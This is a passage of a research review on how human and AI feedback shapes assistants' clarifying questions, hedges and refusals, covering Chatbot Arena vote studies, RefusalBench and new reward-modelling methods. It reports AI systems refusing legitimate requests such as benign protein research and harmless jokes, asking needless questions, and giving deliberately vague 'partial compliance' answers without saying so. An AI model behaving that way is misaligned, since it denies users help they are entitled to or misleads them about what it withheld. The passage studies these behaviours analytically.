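### The case against asking

A clarifying question takes up one of the user's turns even when the assistant already has enough information. If the estimate for OpenAssistant is right, about 77% of messages don't leave out anything critical, so an assistant that always asked would ask more than three needless questions for every useful one. Always asking would be worthwhile only if each useful question helped the user more than three times as much as a needless one inconvenienced them.

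A model's own judgment of ambiguity would be of limited help. Most of the models that Su and Cardie tested were worse at recognizing clear questions than ambiguous ones, so if they asked for clarification whenever they suspected ambiguity, they would ask many needless clarifying questions.

Telling a model to ask questions can make it ask more often without improving its timing. In their 2023 study, Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to clarify ambiguities and ask follow-up questions like a trained therapist, without overdoing it. The share of its messages with a follow-up question rose from 11% to 42%, well above the human supporters' 28%, and the timing of these questions also improved. Clarifying questions rose from none to 1.16% of messages, but their timing was slightly worse than random, with kappa falling from 0 to –1.65 on the scale used above.

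GPT-5.4 also asked too much when Dutta and colleagues told it to clarify anything ambiguous. On factual questions, wrong assumptions fell from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation, but clarifying questions that repeated something already asked or answered rose from 0.12 to 1.83. Conversations grew from 1.90 to 4.20 turns, and accuracy fell from 63.5% to 59.8%.

Asking this way took about 4.3 extra turns for each wrong assumption avoided (2.30 extra turns divided by 0.53 wrong assumptions). The turn counts already include the user's corrections, so asking is worthwhile only if a wrong assumption does further harm that outweighs 4.3 extra turns. The table also shows this ratio for a more careful prompt, which the researchers developed by having an AI tool look for recurring mistakes in 600 conversations from the same benchmarks.

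| Task | Extra turns per wrong assumption avoided, when told to ask | With the more careful prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| Database queries | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Charts | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The careful prompt avoided fewer wrong assumptions in total, but it took fewer questions to avoid each one on all three tasks. All the requests in these tests were ambiguous, so both prompts would probably need more questions per wrong assumption avoided in ordinary use.

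Besides taking extra turns, users have to read the replies. In Herlihy and colleagues' simulation, a few questions made the shortest first reply, while direct answers to very vague requests were the longest. That comparison leaves out the assistant's second reply and the user's effort in answering the questions. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) scores whole conversations instead. An assistant earns 1 point for identifying what the user meant and loses points for each token it writes and for questions that are redundant or don't help. The paper finds that models with similar accuracy can differ substantially in efficiency.

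Coding agents face the same trade-off. *Asking What Matters* (2026) finds that performance on software tasks often levels off or declines as agents ask more questions, while the burden on users grows. According to *CONTRA* (2026), agents that decide for themselves when to ask often miss necessary questions, but a method that asks whenever several draft programs behave differently asks many unnecessary ones. How often a model asks is therefore a poor measure, on its own, of how well it clarifies. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that methods that ask about vague instructions at similar rates can differ substantially in how accurately they judge whether a question is needed.

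## How do cautious refusals fare in side-by-side votes?

Refusals lose side-by-side votes far more often than hedges or clarifying questions do. Hedged texts won about 47% of comparisons in the earlier data and replies with questions won about 43%, while Chatbot Arena replies that declined on ethical grounds won only 4% of the time against an ordinary answer. But a lost vote is weaker evidence against a refusal than against a hedge, because the voter is the person whose request the model turned down, and the people a refusal might protect don't vote.

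### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analyzed 49,938 comparisons in which a user wrote one message, read two models' replies, and picked a winner or declared a tie. Pasch labeled 3,500 replies by hand and trained a classifier on them, which categorized 88% of test replies correctly. In an ethical refusal, the model declines because the request may be illegal, harmful or inappropriate. In an abstention, which Pasch calls a technical refusal, the model declines because it lacks the information or ability to answer. In a disclaimer, the model raises one of these concerns but still attempts the task.

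| Type of reply | Share of all replies | Wins | Losses | Ties | Wins against ordinary replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |
| Abstention | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |

Both replies in a comparison respond to the same prompt, so the last column can't be explained only by models refusing unpopular prompts. The column also shows that adding a warning to an answer loses far fewer votes than withholding the answer.

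Pasch then ran the refused prompts through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags content such as violence, hate speech and illegal activity. The tool flagged 30% of the prompts that drew an ethical refusal. Many of the rest were low-stakes, such as requests for lighthearted jokes or for help cheating in a video game. On unflagged prompts, refusals won 7% of comparisons and lost 55%. On flagged prompts, they won 11% and lost 43%. When the prompt involved hate speech or illegal activity, they won 15–17%.

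Pasch concludes that users accept refusals more readily when the request is clearly harmful. That may be true, but these figures don't account for the other model's response. If one model refuses a flagged prompt, the other is probably more likely to refuse too, which would turn some losses into ties even if users' attitudes were the same.

Ethical refusals also won more often when they were longer or more similar to the user's prompt. The win rate was 9 points higher for each standard deviation increase in length and 1.6 points higher for each standard deviation increase in similarity. Longer refusals may have won partly because they offered more help, rather than because they were better phrased, since Pasch counted a reply as a refusal even if it went on to suggest a legal alternative.

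### What refusals cost a developer

Pasch estimates that an ethical refusal lowers the win rate by 37 percentage points, after controlling for the models involved and the length and relevance of the replies. Since only 2.7% of replies were ethical refusals, they would lower an average model's overall win rate by about 1 point. Small differences can still matter commercially. Willison wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) that Arena scores were influencing how people judged billions of dollars of investment.

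A refusal can also send users to a competitor. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used Arena votes to estimate how users, given the chance of a refusal, decide whether to send a risky prompt and which model they prefer. They find that proprietary models give better replies but refuse more often, which lets weaker open-source models compete for risky prompts. If every developer had to follow the same moderation rules, proprietary models could gain an even larger share of the market.

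A developer that refuses requests its rivals accept loses users. Some of those users will get the same help from a rival, so the refusal protects other people less than it would if every developer refused. Common rules would reduce both problems, though they might also make the market more concentrated.

In conversation logs, the effect of a refusal on whether users continue seems to vary a lot between models and groups of users. Because language models write with some randomness, the same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared how often users sent another message in the two cases. The main results cover 13 samples, each pairing one model with one set of conversations. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, and in the other six it had no clear effect.

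Users of Koala-13B, an early open model, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue the conversation after a refusal, but the gap shrank to a statistically uncertain 3 points when Kireyev compared similar prompts. People who send risky prompts often leave early whatever the model replies.

Keeping a user in the conversation doesn't necessarily benefit the user or anyone else. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo sample, users retried or escalated the refused request in 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal. If the refusal was right, it may be good that the user gives up. Kireyev therefore treats lost engagement as a drawback to weigh against the harm prevented, not as a reason to refuse less.

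### Do softer refusals do better?

Some ways of refusing annoy users less than others. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people in the US rate 3,840 replies, one at a time, on seven-point scales for measures such as helpfulness, satisfaction and frustration. The researchers assigned each participant a request and a motive, such as asking for classic jokes either to fill a coffee-table book or to adapt them to offend people. The reply was a full answer, a flat refusal, a refusal with an explanation, an offer of related help, or "partial compliance", meaning general information without details that the user could act on.

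Participants liked full answers best, whatever their motive. Partial compliance came second, lowering positive ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Participants with a malicious motive reacted more negatively to refusals than those with a benign one. Participants' ratings reflected what they wanted from the model, even when the instructions said that they meant to harm someone.

However, these participants were playing a role, the requests were mild, and the researchers had checked that no reply contained harmful content. The experiment doesn't show that people would approve of real help with a serious crime.

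Partial compliance also has a drawback that satisfaction ratings could easily miss. Zheng and colleagues define it as giving a deliberately vague answer without stating that the model is refusing. A user who doesn't notice that something is missing may rely on the incomplete answer instead of looking elsewhere.

The researchers then scored the same five styles with five reward models and with GPT-4o as a judge. Unlike the participants, most of these evaluators responded strongly to the motive. On innocent-sounding requests, they favored full answers and partial compliance when the motive was benign, but flat or explained refusals when it was malicious. Two reward models still ranked the full answer first on harmful-sounding requests, whatever the motive. Partial compliance often ranked last among the four kinds of refusal, and the nine assistants that Zheng and colleagues tested used it least.

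*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 3,200 replies and found that most models justified refusals on ethical grounds, which shifts the blame onto the user. Arena users seem to dislike this kind of explanation the most.

Explanations can help, at least for abstentions. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people 18 questions each, with a mix of right and wrong answers from an AI system. For four of the five groups, the system declined to answer either two or four of the questions. It gave two of these groups a short reason, such as that it had found conflicting information. The table shows average satisfaction with these abstentions on a scale from 1 to 5.

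| How often the system declined | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 18 questions | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 of 18 questions | 1.24 | 1.41 |

The improvement in the second row is small enough to be due to chance. Giving a brief reason therefore made occasional abstentions more acceptable but had little effect when the system abstained often.

Participants were much more satisfied with wrong answers than with abstentions. The gap in the reported averages was roughly 1.6 points, about twice the gap between right and wrong answers, even though participants could tell that the wrong answers were less accurate. A system trained on these ratings would learn to guess even when it was certain to be wrong. OpenAI, by contrast, ranks abstaining above answering incorrectly.

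The penalty didn't carry over to the overall ratings that Nahar and colleagues collected at the end, where systems that sometimes declined scored about as well as the one that always answered. But participants didn't consider the answers those systems did give any more accurate. The experiment didn't include requests that a model might refuse for safety reasons, and people may react differently to those refusals.

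### AI judges are more lenient

AI judges penalize ethical refusals less than users do. In a second paper, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same Arena comparisons. Users declare ties far more often than these models do, so the last two columns exclude ties.

| Judge | Ethical refusals: wins / losses | Abstentions: wins / losses | Ethical refusals: share of decided votes won | Abstentions: share of decided votes won |
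|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena users | 8% / 51% | 16% / 46% | 14% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 31% / 50% | 27% / 59% | 38% | 31% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% / 58% | 24% / 66% | 32% | 27% |

With controls for length and relevance, an ethical refusal lowered a response's win rate by 32 points when users were the judges, 23 when Llama was and 12 when GPT-4o was. Abstentions lowered the win rate more than ethical refusals did with both model judges, but less with users.

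Pasch suggests that the judges' own safety training led them to rate such refusals more highly, but didn't test this explanation. Another possible reason is that the judges hadn't made the request themselves. People reading someone else's conversation might also be more lenient, but the study didn't include such a group.

The bias in the training data therefore depends on who judges the responses. AI judges also tend to penalize hedges, so a developer who replaced users with them could get a model that refuses more and hedges less. The judges' leniency toward refusals doesn't show that they assessed the risks correctly, since a judge that rewarded any mention of ethics would also favor needless refusals.

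### Why trained models still refuse

Models trained only on users' votes would probably refuse very little, so developers add other signals. Some, including the Llama 2 and Index SLM teams, collect separate safety labels. Others train models on written guidelines or reward them for following safety rules. Keeping the labels separate matters because the reward model described earlier, which was trained on mixed helpfulness and harmlessness labels, was more vulnerable to jailbreaks.

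These measures can also make models refuse legitimate requests. Jordan (2026) notes in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* that the classic tests of over-refusal were close to saturated by August 2026. But models still refuse some legitimate specialized requests. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 141 prompts about designing and analyzing proteins. The prompts came in sets of three, with similar tasks but different targets: a human protein with no known biosecurity concern (benign), a protein from a more dangerous organism (borderline), and a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled pathogens (dual-use).

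The models refused 20% of the benign prompts on average, with rates ranging from 0% to 91.5%. The table shows six of the models. Its last column gives Youden's J, the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the rate on benign ones, in percentage points.

| Model | Benign prompts refused | Borderline | Dual-use | Dual-use minus benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 3.8 |
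| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 23.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100% | 67.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.5 |

Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many benign prompts as Opus 4.5. It couldn't refuse more of the dual-use prompts, because Opus 4.5 already refused all of them, and its refusal rate on borderline prompts was only 4 percentage points higher. Nearly all of the extra refusals on this test were of legitimate research.

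Grok 4.20 has the highest J, but it isn't necessarily the best choice for every purpose, because J gives equal weight to refusing a benign prompt and answering a dual-use one. Opus 4.5's refusal rate was about 30 points higher than Grok's on benign prompts and 18 points higher on dual-use ones. If users sent 1,000 benign requests for every dual-use one, Opus would be better only if one dual-use answer did more harm than about 1,600 needless refusals. That could be true for help with a pandemic pathogen, but probably not for most of these prompts, because even the dual-use ones described legitimate research.

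The results may also be weak evidence of what the models learned from comparisons. Almost all refusals from Anthropic's models came with the same kind of reason, which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign of a filter around the model rather than case-by-case decisions. The researchers also wrote 15 prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse. Anthropic's models refused all of them, always through a content filter. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only once in 75 attempts, so a low refusal rate on benign prompts can mean that a model refuses almost nothing.

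Newer models can still refuse for reasons that have little to do with harm. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) asked models to choose between a sure outcome and a gamble, and had to exclude Claude Opus 5.5 from its analysis because the model refused so often. In one task, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. The earlier Opus 5 never refused.

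### Harm to people who don't vote

Whether a refusal is right depends on several quantities that the requester's vote doesn't measure. Suppose a share $q$ of the people who send a request would use the answer to cause harm $H$ to others, and a refusal prevents a fraction $d$ of that harm. The rest still happens because those users find help elsewhere. Refusing costs each legitimate user $c$. Leaving aside the malicious users' own disappointment, the average value of refusing is

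$$V = q\,d\,H - (1-q)\,c,$$

which is positive when

$$q > \frac{c}{c + dH}.$$

In the earlier example, one requester in 1,000 is malicious and would do 100,000 units of harm, and a refusal leaves each of the others 1 unit worse off. That example assumed that refusing prevents all of the harm. If the same information is easy to find elsewhere and refusing prevents only a thousandth of the harm, the average benefit of about 99 units per request becomes a loss of about 0.9. Self-interested requesters would vote for the answer in both cases, so their votes can't show in which case refusing is right.

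This argument justifies a refusal only when refusing would prevent a plausible harm, and the availability of less cautious models makes $d$ smaller. An answer can also benefit people outside the conversation. The benign prompts in RefusalBench use human proteins from a database of possible drug targets, so refusing such requests could slow work that would help patients. $c$ should include the patients' loss as well as the researcher's.

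A user's vote is much better evidence of whether a refusal was right when the request affects almost nobody else. If someone asks for a harmless joke and votes against the refusal, the vote usually doesn't leave out anyone else's interests. The exceptions are requests that could hurt the user later, such as those about self-harm. The moderation tool didn't flag 70% of the prompts behind the ethical refusals on Chatbot Arena, so many of those refusals were probably mistakes, although the tool can miss subtle risks.

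For requests that could endanger other people, developers need to estimate $q$, $d$ and $H$ from other sources, such as records of misuse and expert tests of how much a model's help adds to what people can already find.

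## Can feedback record the size of a preference?

Raters can say how much better one reply is than another. If they know which answers are wrong, these amounts are enough for a useful hedge to outscore the plain answer. Small experiments with this kind of feedback have had encouraging results, but none looked separately at hedges, clarifying questions or refusals. Developers can also estimate the strength of a preference from signals that are easier to collect, such as a "slightly better" label or agreement among raters. Those signals help reward models a little, but they understate the large, rare benefits that matter most for these behaviors.

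### Asking raters what they would pay

Whitfill and Slocum borrow a measure from economics called willingness to pay. A rater picks the better of two replies and then states the most they would pay to get it instead of the other one.

The method uses money because $5 is worth five times as much as $1, whereas a reply rated 5 isn't necessarily five times as good as one rated 1. Some raters name larger sums than others for everything, so the method divides each rater's sums by their standard deviation.

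A reward model then learns scores whose differences match the payments. If $w_i$ is the payment for replacing reply $y_i$ with the better reply $y_i'$ on prompt $x_i$, training minimizes

$$\sum_i \big(r(x_i, y_i') - r(x_i, y_i) - w_i\big)^2.$$

CDPO, a version of DPO (the C stands for "cardinal"), fits the language model to the payments directly. Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility result doesn't apply to payment data. They prove that with enough payments to cover every prompt and pair of replies, the reward-model version always finds the best available model.

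In the hedging example, raters who know the truth would pay 1 unit for the plain version in 90% of cases and 20 units for the hedged version in the other 10%. If $g$ is the hedge's score relative to the plain answer, training minimizes

$$0.9\,(g + 1)^2 + 0.1\,(g - 20)^2,$$

which gives $g = 1.1$, the hedge's average value.

This result depends on a few large payments. A sample of 10 comparisons has a 35% chance of containing no wrong answers, in which case $g$ is –1. A developer who treated very large payments as typing errors and capped them could also lose the benefit, because any cap below 9 units would again make the hedge score lower than the plain answer.

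Dividing by the standard deviation can cause a similar problem. Suppose the college-admissions chatbot's grant information makes each high-income student 1 unit worse off and each low-income student 100 units better off. If 80% of users have high incomes, the average benefit is 19.2 units. Suppose also that one in ten comparisons matters this much to the low-income students, and that all other payments in both groups are 1 unit. The low-income students' payments then have a standard deviation of about 30. Dividing by it reduces their 100 units to about 3.3, while the high-income students' 1 unit stays about the same. The average falls to about –0.1, so the chatbot learns to leave out the grants.

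### Three experiments

Whitfill and Slocum hired five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, who gave more than 25,000 judgments on replies from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. The labelers estimated that naming a sum took them 6–10% longer than picking a winner. They agreed about 67% of the time on a small set of pairs that several of them judged.

The first experiment tested whether payments for single replies predict which model a person prefers overall. Labelers judged replies to three prompts and then chose between two models that differed only on those prompts. Training adjusted only the mix between the two models. CDPO gave more weight to the model the labeler preferred in 90.27% of 401 cases, compared with 83.29% for DPO. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases, where CDPO was right 91.67% of the time and DPO 33.33% (both counted as right if the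 labeler was indifferent). This is good evidence that the payments are informative about trade-offs. But the same person supplied the payments and the overall choice, so the experiment would not reveal a mistake that affected both.

In the second experiment, a reward model acted as the rater. It supplied the exact difference in score for CDPO and only the winner for DPO. The model trained with CDPO reached a 50% higher average reward, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. However, the labels contained no human error, and the same reward model graded the results. The experiment shows how much exact amounts would help if people could provide them.

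The third experiment used the labelers' actual payments to train a 7-billion-parameter model. The first five rows of the table show how often the model ranked two replies in the same order as the labeler.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
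| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did better than DPO on the pairs that labelers cared about most and worse on style, and it didn't rank more pairs correctly overall. This is the trade-off the method should make if the payments are accurate. But the style percentages equal six ninths and five ninths, so there may have been few style pairs. On Arena-Hard, CDPO won about 55% more often than DPO but still lost more than nine times out of ten.

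The size of the advantage also depended heavily on the penalty for drift. At $\beta = 0.01$, CDPO's payment-weighted accuracy was 75.6% and DPO's was 47.2%. At $\beta = 0.25$, both methods ranked 34% of all pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing. Because results varied this much and there are no error margins for the third experiment, a gap of four points is weak evidence.

The labelers never had to pay the sums they named. People often name higher sums when no money changes hands, although Whitfill and Slocum argue from the economics literature that the difference is usually not large. Asking people directly for a price, as Whitfill and Slocum did, is at least more accurate than inferring one. Marketing Center's *Quick but not dirty* summarizes a meta-analysis of 47 papers on consumer goods, in which indirect methods overestimated people's actual valuations by 10 percentage points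 more than direct ones.

If raters overstated every sum by the same factor, training would have the same result, because dividing by the standard deviation removes that factor. Exaggerating small annoyances more than serious harms would be a problem, because the hedge could then score below the plain answer, as described earlier.

### Slightly better or significantly better

Graded labels are an older and cheaper way to record strength. For Llama 2, Meta used its four-level labels to set a margin $m$, which is the lead that the chosen reply should have over the rejected one. The reward model minimized

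$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}) - m\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}},$$

with margins such as 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". In Meta's tests, these margins raised accuracy on the "significantly better" pairs from 79.1% to 80.7%, but average accuracy only from 62.5% to 62.9%. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta later dropped the margin because its benefit diminished as the amount of data grew. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, some developers have improved their models with strength ratings.

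Other developers give strong preferences more weight, or treat a grade as the probability that the chosen reply is better. The table applies each approach to the hedging example. It assumes that raters know whether the answer is right, and that they call the plain version "slightly better" when it is and the hedged version "significantly better" when it isn't. As before, the reward model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

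| How training uses strength | Score of the hedge, relative to the plain answer |
|---|---|
| Not at all (Bradley-Terry) | –2.2 |
| Margins of 1 and 3 | –3.1 |
| Weights of 1 and 3 | –1.1 |
| Probabilities of 75% and 95% | –0.75 |
| Weights equal to the payments, 1 and 20 | +0.8 |
| Least squares on the payments | +1.1 |

The margin puts the hedge further behind. It requires an extra lead for the plain answer in the 90% of cases where that answer wins, and the larger margin in the other 10% does little to offset this. Under this loss, the gradient from each comparison has a size of at most 1. When the hedge is 2.2 points behind, a comparison that it wins already has a gradient of 0.9, so a margin can add at most 0.1. Even if raters called the plain answer only "negligibly better", with a margin of 0, the hedge would score about 2.1 points lower.

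Weighting the votes could work, but only if a "significantly better" vote counted more than nine times as much as a "slightly better" one. Four labels aren't enough to determine whether the right factor is 3, 9 or 20.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou et al., 2026) replaces the hand-picked numbers with thresholds that the reward model learns from the labels. If the gap between two replies' scores falls between two neighboring thresholds, the model predicts the corresponding grade. On new pairs with seven possible grades, its prediction was within one level of the rater's grade 72.5% of the time. The best of three older methods reached 48.7%, even after the researchers fitted thresholds to its scores.

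The method also made 35% fewer ranking errors on the RewardBench benchmark than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, and the average score gap in the remaining errors was 87% smaller. The gap may have shrunk partly because scores were smaller overall, since the training penalizes large thresholds. RewardBench is probably a poor test of whether the grades capture importance, because results barely changed when the researchers shifted every training label by one level.

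Even with learned thresholds, the plain answer would usually score higher than the hedge, because each comparison's pull has the same upper limit of 1. The hedge could score higher if the model learned to treat "slightly better" as almost a tie.

### Does agreement measure importance?

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses signs of how strong a preference is that developers may already have, such as how quickly a rater chose or how many raters agreed. People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. But some raters are faster than others on every task, so the method ranks choices by strength only within a group, such as all the choices by one rater. It then trains the reward model to give higher-ranked choices a larger score gap between the two responses. A choice in a group of its own can't be ranked, so the method treats it as an ordinary Bradley-Terry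 comparison.

In simulations, response times allowed the method to match ordinary training with 61–83% of the data. Response times worked poorly on MultiPref, a real dataset with 227 raters and four judgments of each pair. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the extra questions raters answered about each pair obscured the signal. Using raters' own labels of "slight" or "clear" preference improved the score on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 points, which could be due to chance. Using agreement among the four raters improved it by 3.0 points and allowed the method to match ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs.

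Agreement among raters may help because it identifies reliable labels, not because it identifies important differences. If four raters split evenly, the recorded winner is nearly random, and a model will learn better if that pair gets less weight in training. RewardBench 2 can't distinguish the two explanations, because it tests whether a model picks the right reply, not whether it estimates how much the choice matters.

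In the hedging example, agreement among raters shows which preference is stronger only if the raters are noisy. The noisy raters described earlier agree more often when the hedge is better than when the plain version is, so ranking by agreement would correctly treat the preference for the hedge as stronger. Raters who always pick the better version would agree completely in both cases. Even with noisy raters, a ranking doesn't record how much stronger the preference for the hedge is. The hedge is worse on average if that preference is 2 times as large as the other, but better if it is 20 times as large.

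Annotators also agree less often when the difference between two responses is subtle or contested. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes a manual analysis of 100 disagreements from each of two datasets. Common causes included requests with several valid interpretations, differing tastes in length and format, and refusals. A developer who trusted only unanimous votes would therefore learn least about when an AI should ask for clarification and when it should refuse.

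*Judging the Judges* (2026) goes further and proposes ignoring replies that AI judges strongly disagree about. When two judges' ratings of a reply differ strongly, training replaces its reward with the average reward of the other replies to the same prompt, so the model learns neither to repeat the reply nor to avoid it. This protects training from unreliable ratings, but it also discards whatever the model could have learned from a useful, contested reply.

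### Predicting a range of values

Instead of ignoring disagreement, distributional preference learning tries to predict it. The method, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, uses ordinary votes but gives each reply a range of possible scores. In one version, the reward model predicts an average $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each reply, and the probability that $a$ beats $b$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a) - \mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2 + \sigma(b)^2}}\right),$$

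where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version spreads probability over a fixed list of scores. The range is meant to reflect differences between raters or labeling standards, so it doesn't necessarily narrow as data accumulate.

The researchers tested both versions on the mixed dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness labels. They ranked replies either by their average score or by a low score that a reply should fall below only 1% of the time. The table shows how often each model ranked an unsafe reply to a jailbreak prompt above a safe one, and how often it agreed with raters about which reply to a harmless prompt was more helpful.

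| Reward model | Score used | Unsafe reply preferred | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and standard deviation | Average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and standard deviation | Bottom 1% | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of scores | Average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| List of scores | Bottom 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from optimizing the low end of the predicted range. Both versions did worse than the standard model when they used the average instead. For example, one prompt asked for an encyclopedia article about tools for cutting down a stop sign. The model gave the unsafe article a higher average score than the refusal, but also a wider range, because the article was both helpful and harmful. The refusal scored higher at the low end.

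If a developer knows which standard applied to each label, training a separate reward model for each standard is probably better than distributional preference learning, which is more useful when nobody recorded the standard. The model trained only on harmlessness labels, described earlier, rarely scored the unsafe reply higher, though it was useless for judging helpfulness.

Optimizing the low end of the range would also favor the hedge. On the earlier scale, a plain answer is worth 25 when right and 0 when wrong, and a hedged answer is worth 24 or 20. If more than 1% of answers are wrong, the bottom 1% of the range is 0 for the plain answer and 20 for the hedged one, so an assistant trained this way would hedge at any error rate above 1%. With majority votes the threshold is 50%, and the best threshold is 4.8%. A developer could reach the best threshold by using the bottom 4.8% of the range,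 but would first have to know how many points a hedge loses when the answer is right and gains when it is wrong. The calculation also assumes that the model has learned the correct ranges, which votes alone don't guarantee.

Replies that help a few people a lot would rank poorly. The grant information makes most students 1 unit worse off, so the bottom of its range is –1 even if it is worth 100 or 1,000 units to the rest. Content that everyone values at 0 would rank higher. The measure of helpfulness in the table could easily miss such losses because it counts every pair equally.

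Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, offer a more gradual kind of caution that needs no retraining. The language model writes several replies, and the method picks the one with the highest

$$V_a = -\frac{1}{a}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-aR}\big],$$

where $R$ is how satisfied a random user would be and $a$ sets the degree of caution. When $a$ is close to zero, $V_a$ is close to the average. At $a = 1$, the grant information from the example has a value of –0.8 and loses to content worth 0. At $a = 0.1$, it has a value of 1.2 and wins.

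Zou and colleagues also caution that a reply's true average is harder to estimate when raters disagree strongly about it. A reply with twice the spread in its scores needs about four times as many ratings for the same precision. A useful but contested reply could therefore win under their rule for estimating averages only after enough people had rated it.

A bell curve also poorly describes readers' reactions to a reply that slightly annoys 80% of them and greatly helps 20%. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) introduces a reward model that can predict a distribution with several peaks, and it does so more often when human raters disagree about a reply. Developers could use these predictions to find divisive replies and examine them individually, as Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend, before deciding whether caution is appropriate.

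### Mistakes that raters don't see

A rater who doesn't notice an error won't give up anything to avoid it, and one who can't check any answers has to guess how often they are wrong. A rater who correctly guesses 10% should give up 1.1 units for the hedge each time, but one who guesses 2% would give up about 0.6 units to have it removed.

Agreement and predicted ranges can be even more misleading here. If nobody notices a mistake, raters agree that the plain answer is better, so a method that ranks preferences by agreement treats this as a strong preference. Because the raters don't disagree, distributional preference learning can also predict a narrow range for a wrong answer that would do serious harm.

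## Does judging the outcome of a conversation help?

Training on the outcomes of conversations has usually made assistants more useful in experiments, including some with real people. When raters see how a conversation turns out, they credit a clarifying question for the answer it leads to and penalize a confident mistake that the user has acted on. But in all of this training, language models played the users. Counting which outcome each user prefers can also still favor the behavior that is worse on average.

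### Judging after the user replies

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that models rarely ask because annotators judge each reply before the user has responded to it. They propose double-turn judgment and test it on short factual questions. Someone who asks for the highest-paid football player, for example, may mean soccer or American football. The method works as follows:

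1. The model writes six possible clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. Simulated users stand in for the people who might have asked, with one user for each distinct answer that human annotators accepted.
3. A second model, which knows the answer each user expects, writes that user's reply to each clarifying question.
4. A third model reads the reply and gives a final answer.
5. Each clarifying question gets a score equal to the share of users whose final answer exactly matches the one they expected. The direct answer gets a score in the same way, except that all users receive the same answer.
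6. The direct answer wins ties. DPO then trains the model on pairs of higher- and lower-ranked replies.

The researchers tested the trained models on 1,960 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset that lists the possible answers to ambiguous questions. About 60% of the questions were ambiguous, with an average of 3.7 answers each. The table shows F1 scores, which depend on both how many of a model's answers are correct and how many of the expected answers it gives.

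| What the model does | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, after fine-tuning on example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, after further training with a single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, after further training on outcomes | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, after fine-tuning | 21.3 | 28.2 | 20.3 |
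| Chooses whether to ask, after further training on outcomes | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

For Llama 3, learning to ask added 6.7 points, and training on outcomes added another 5. The single-turn reward model slightly lowered the score. The models that always ask learned only from comparisons between clarifying questions, so their results show that outcomes help a model pick a better question, but don't show that they correct a bias against asking.

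The results are weaker when the model also has to decide whether to ask. Training on outcomes raised Llama 3's score by only 0.9 points, to 29.1, and the model asked in 57% of cases. Using the best always-asking model for a random 57% of cases and the direct model for the rest should score about 31.5. The shortfall is larger for Llama 2 and Gemma. The trained Llama 2 model's decisions also matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking at random equally often. It was somewhat better at recognizing questions it could answer correctly without help.

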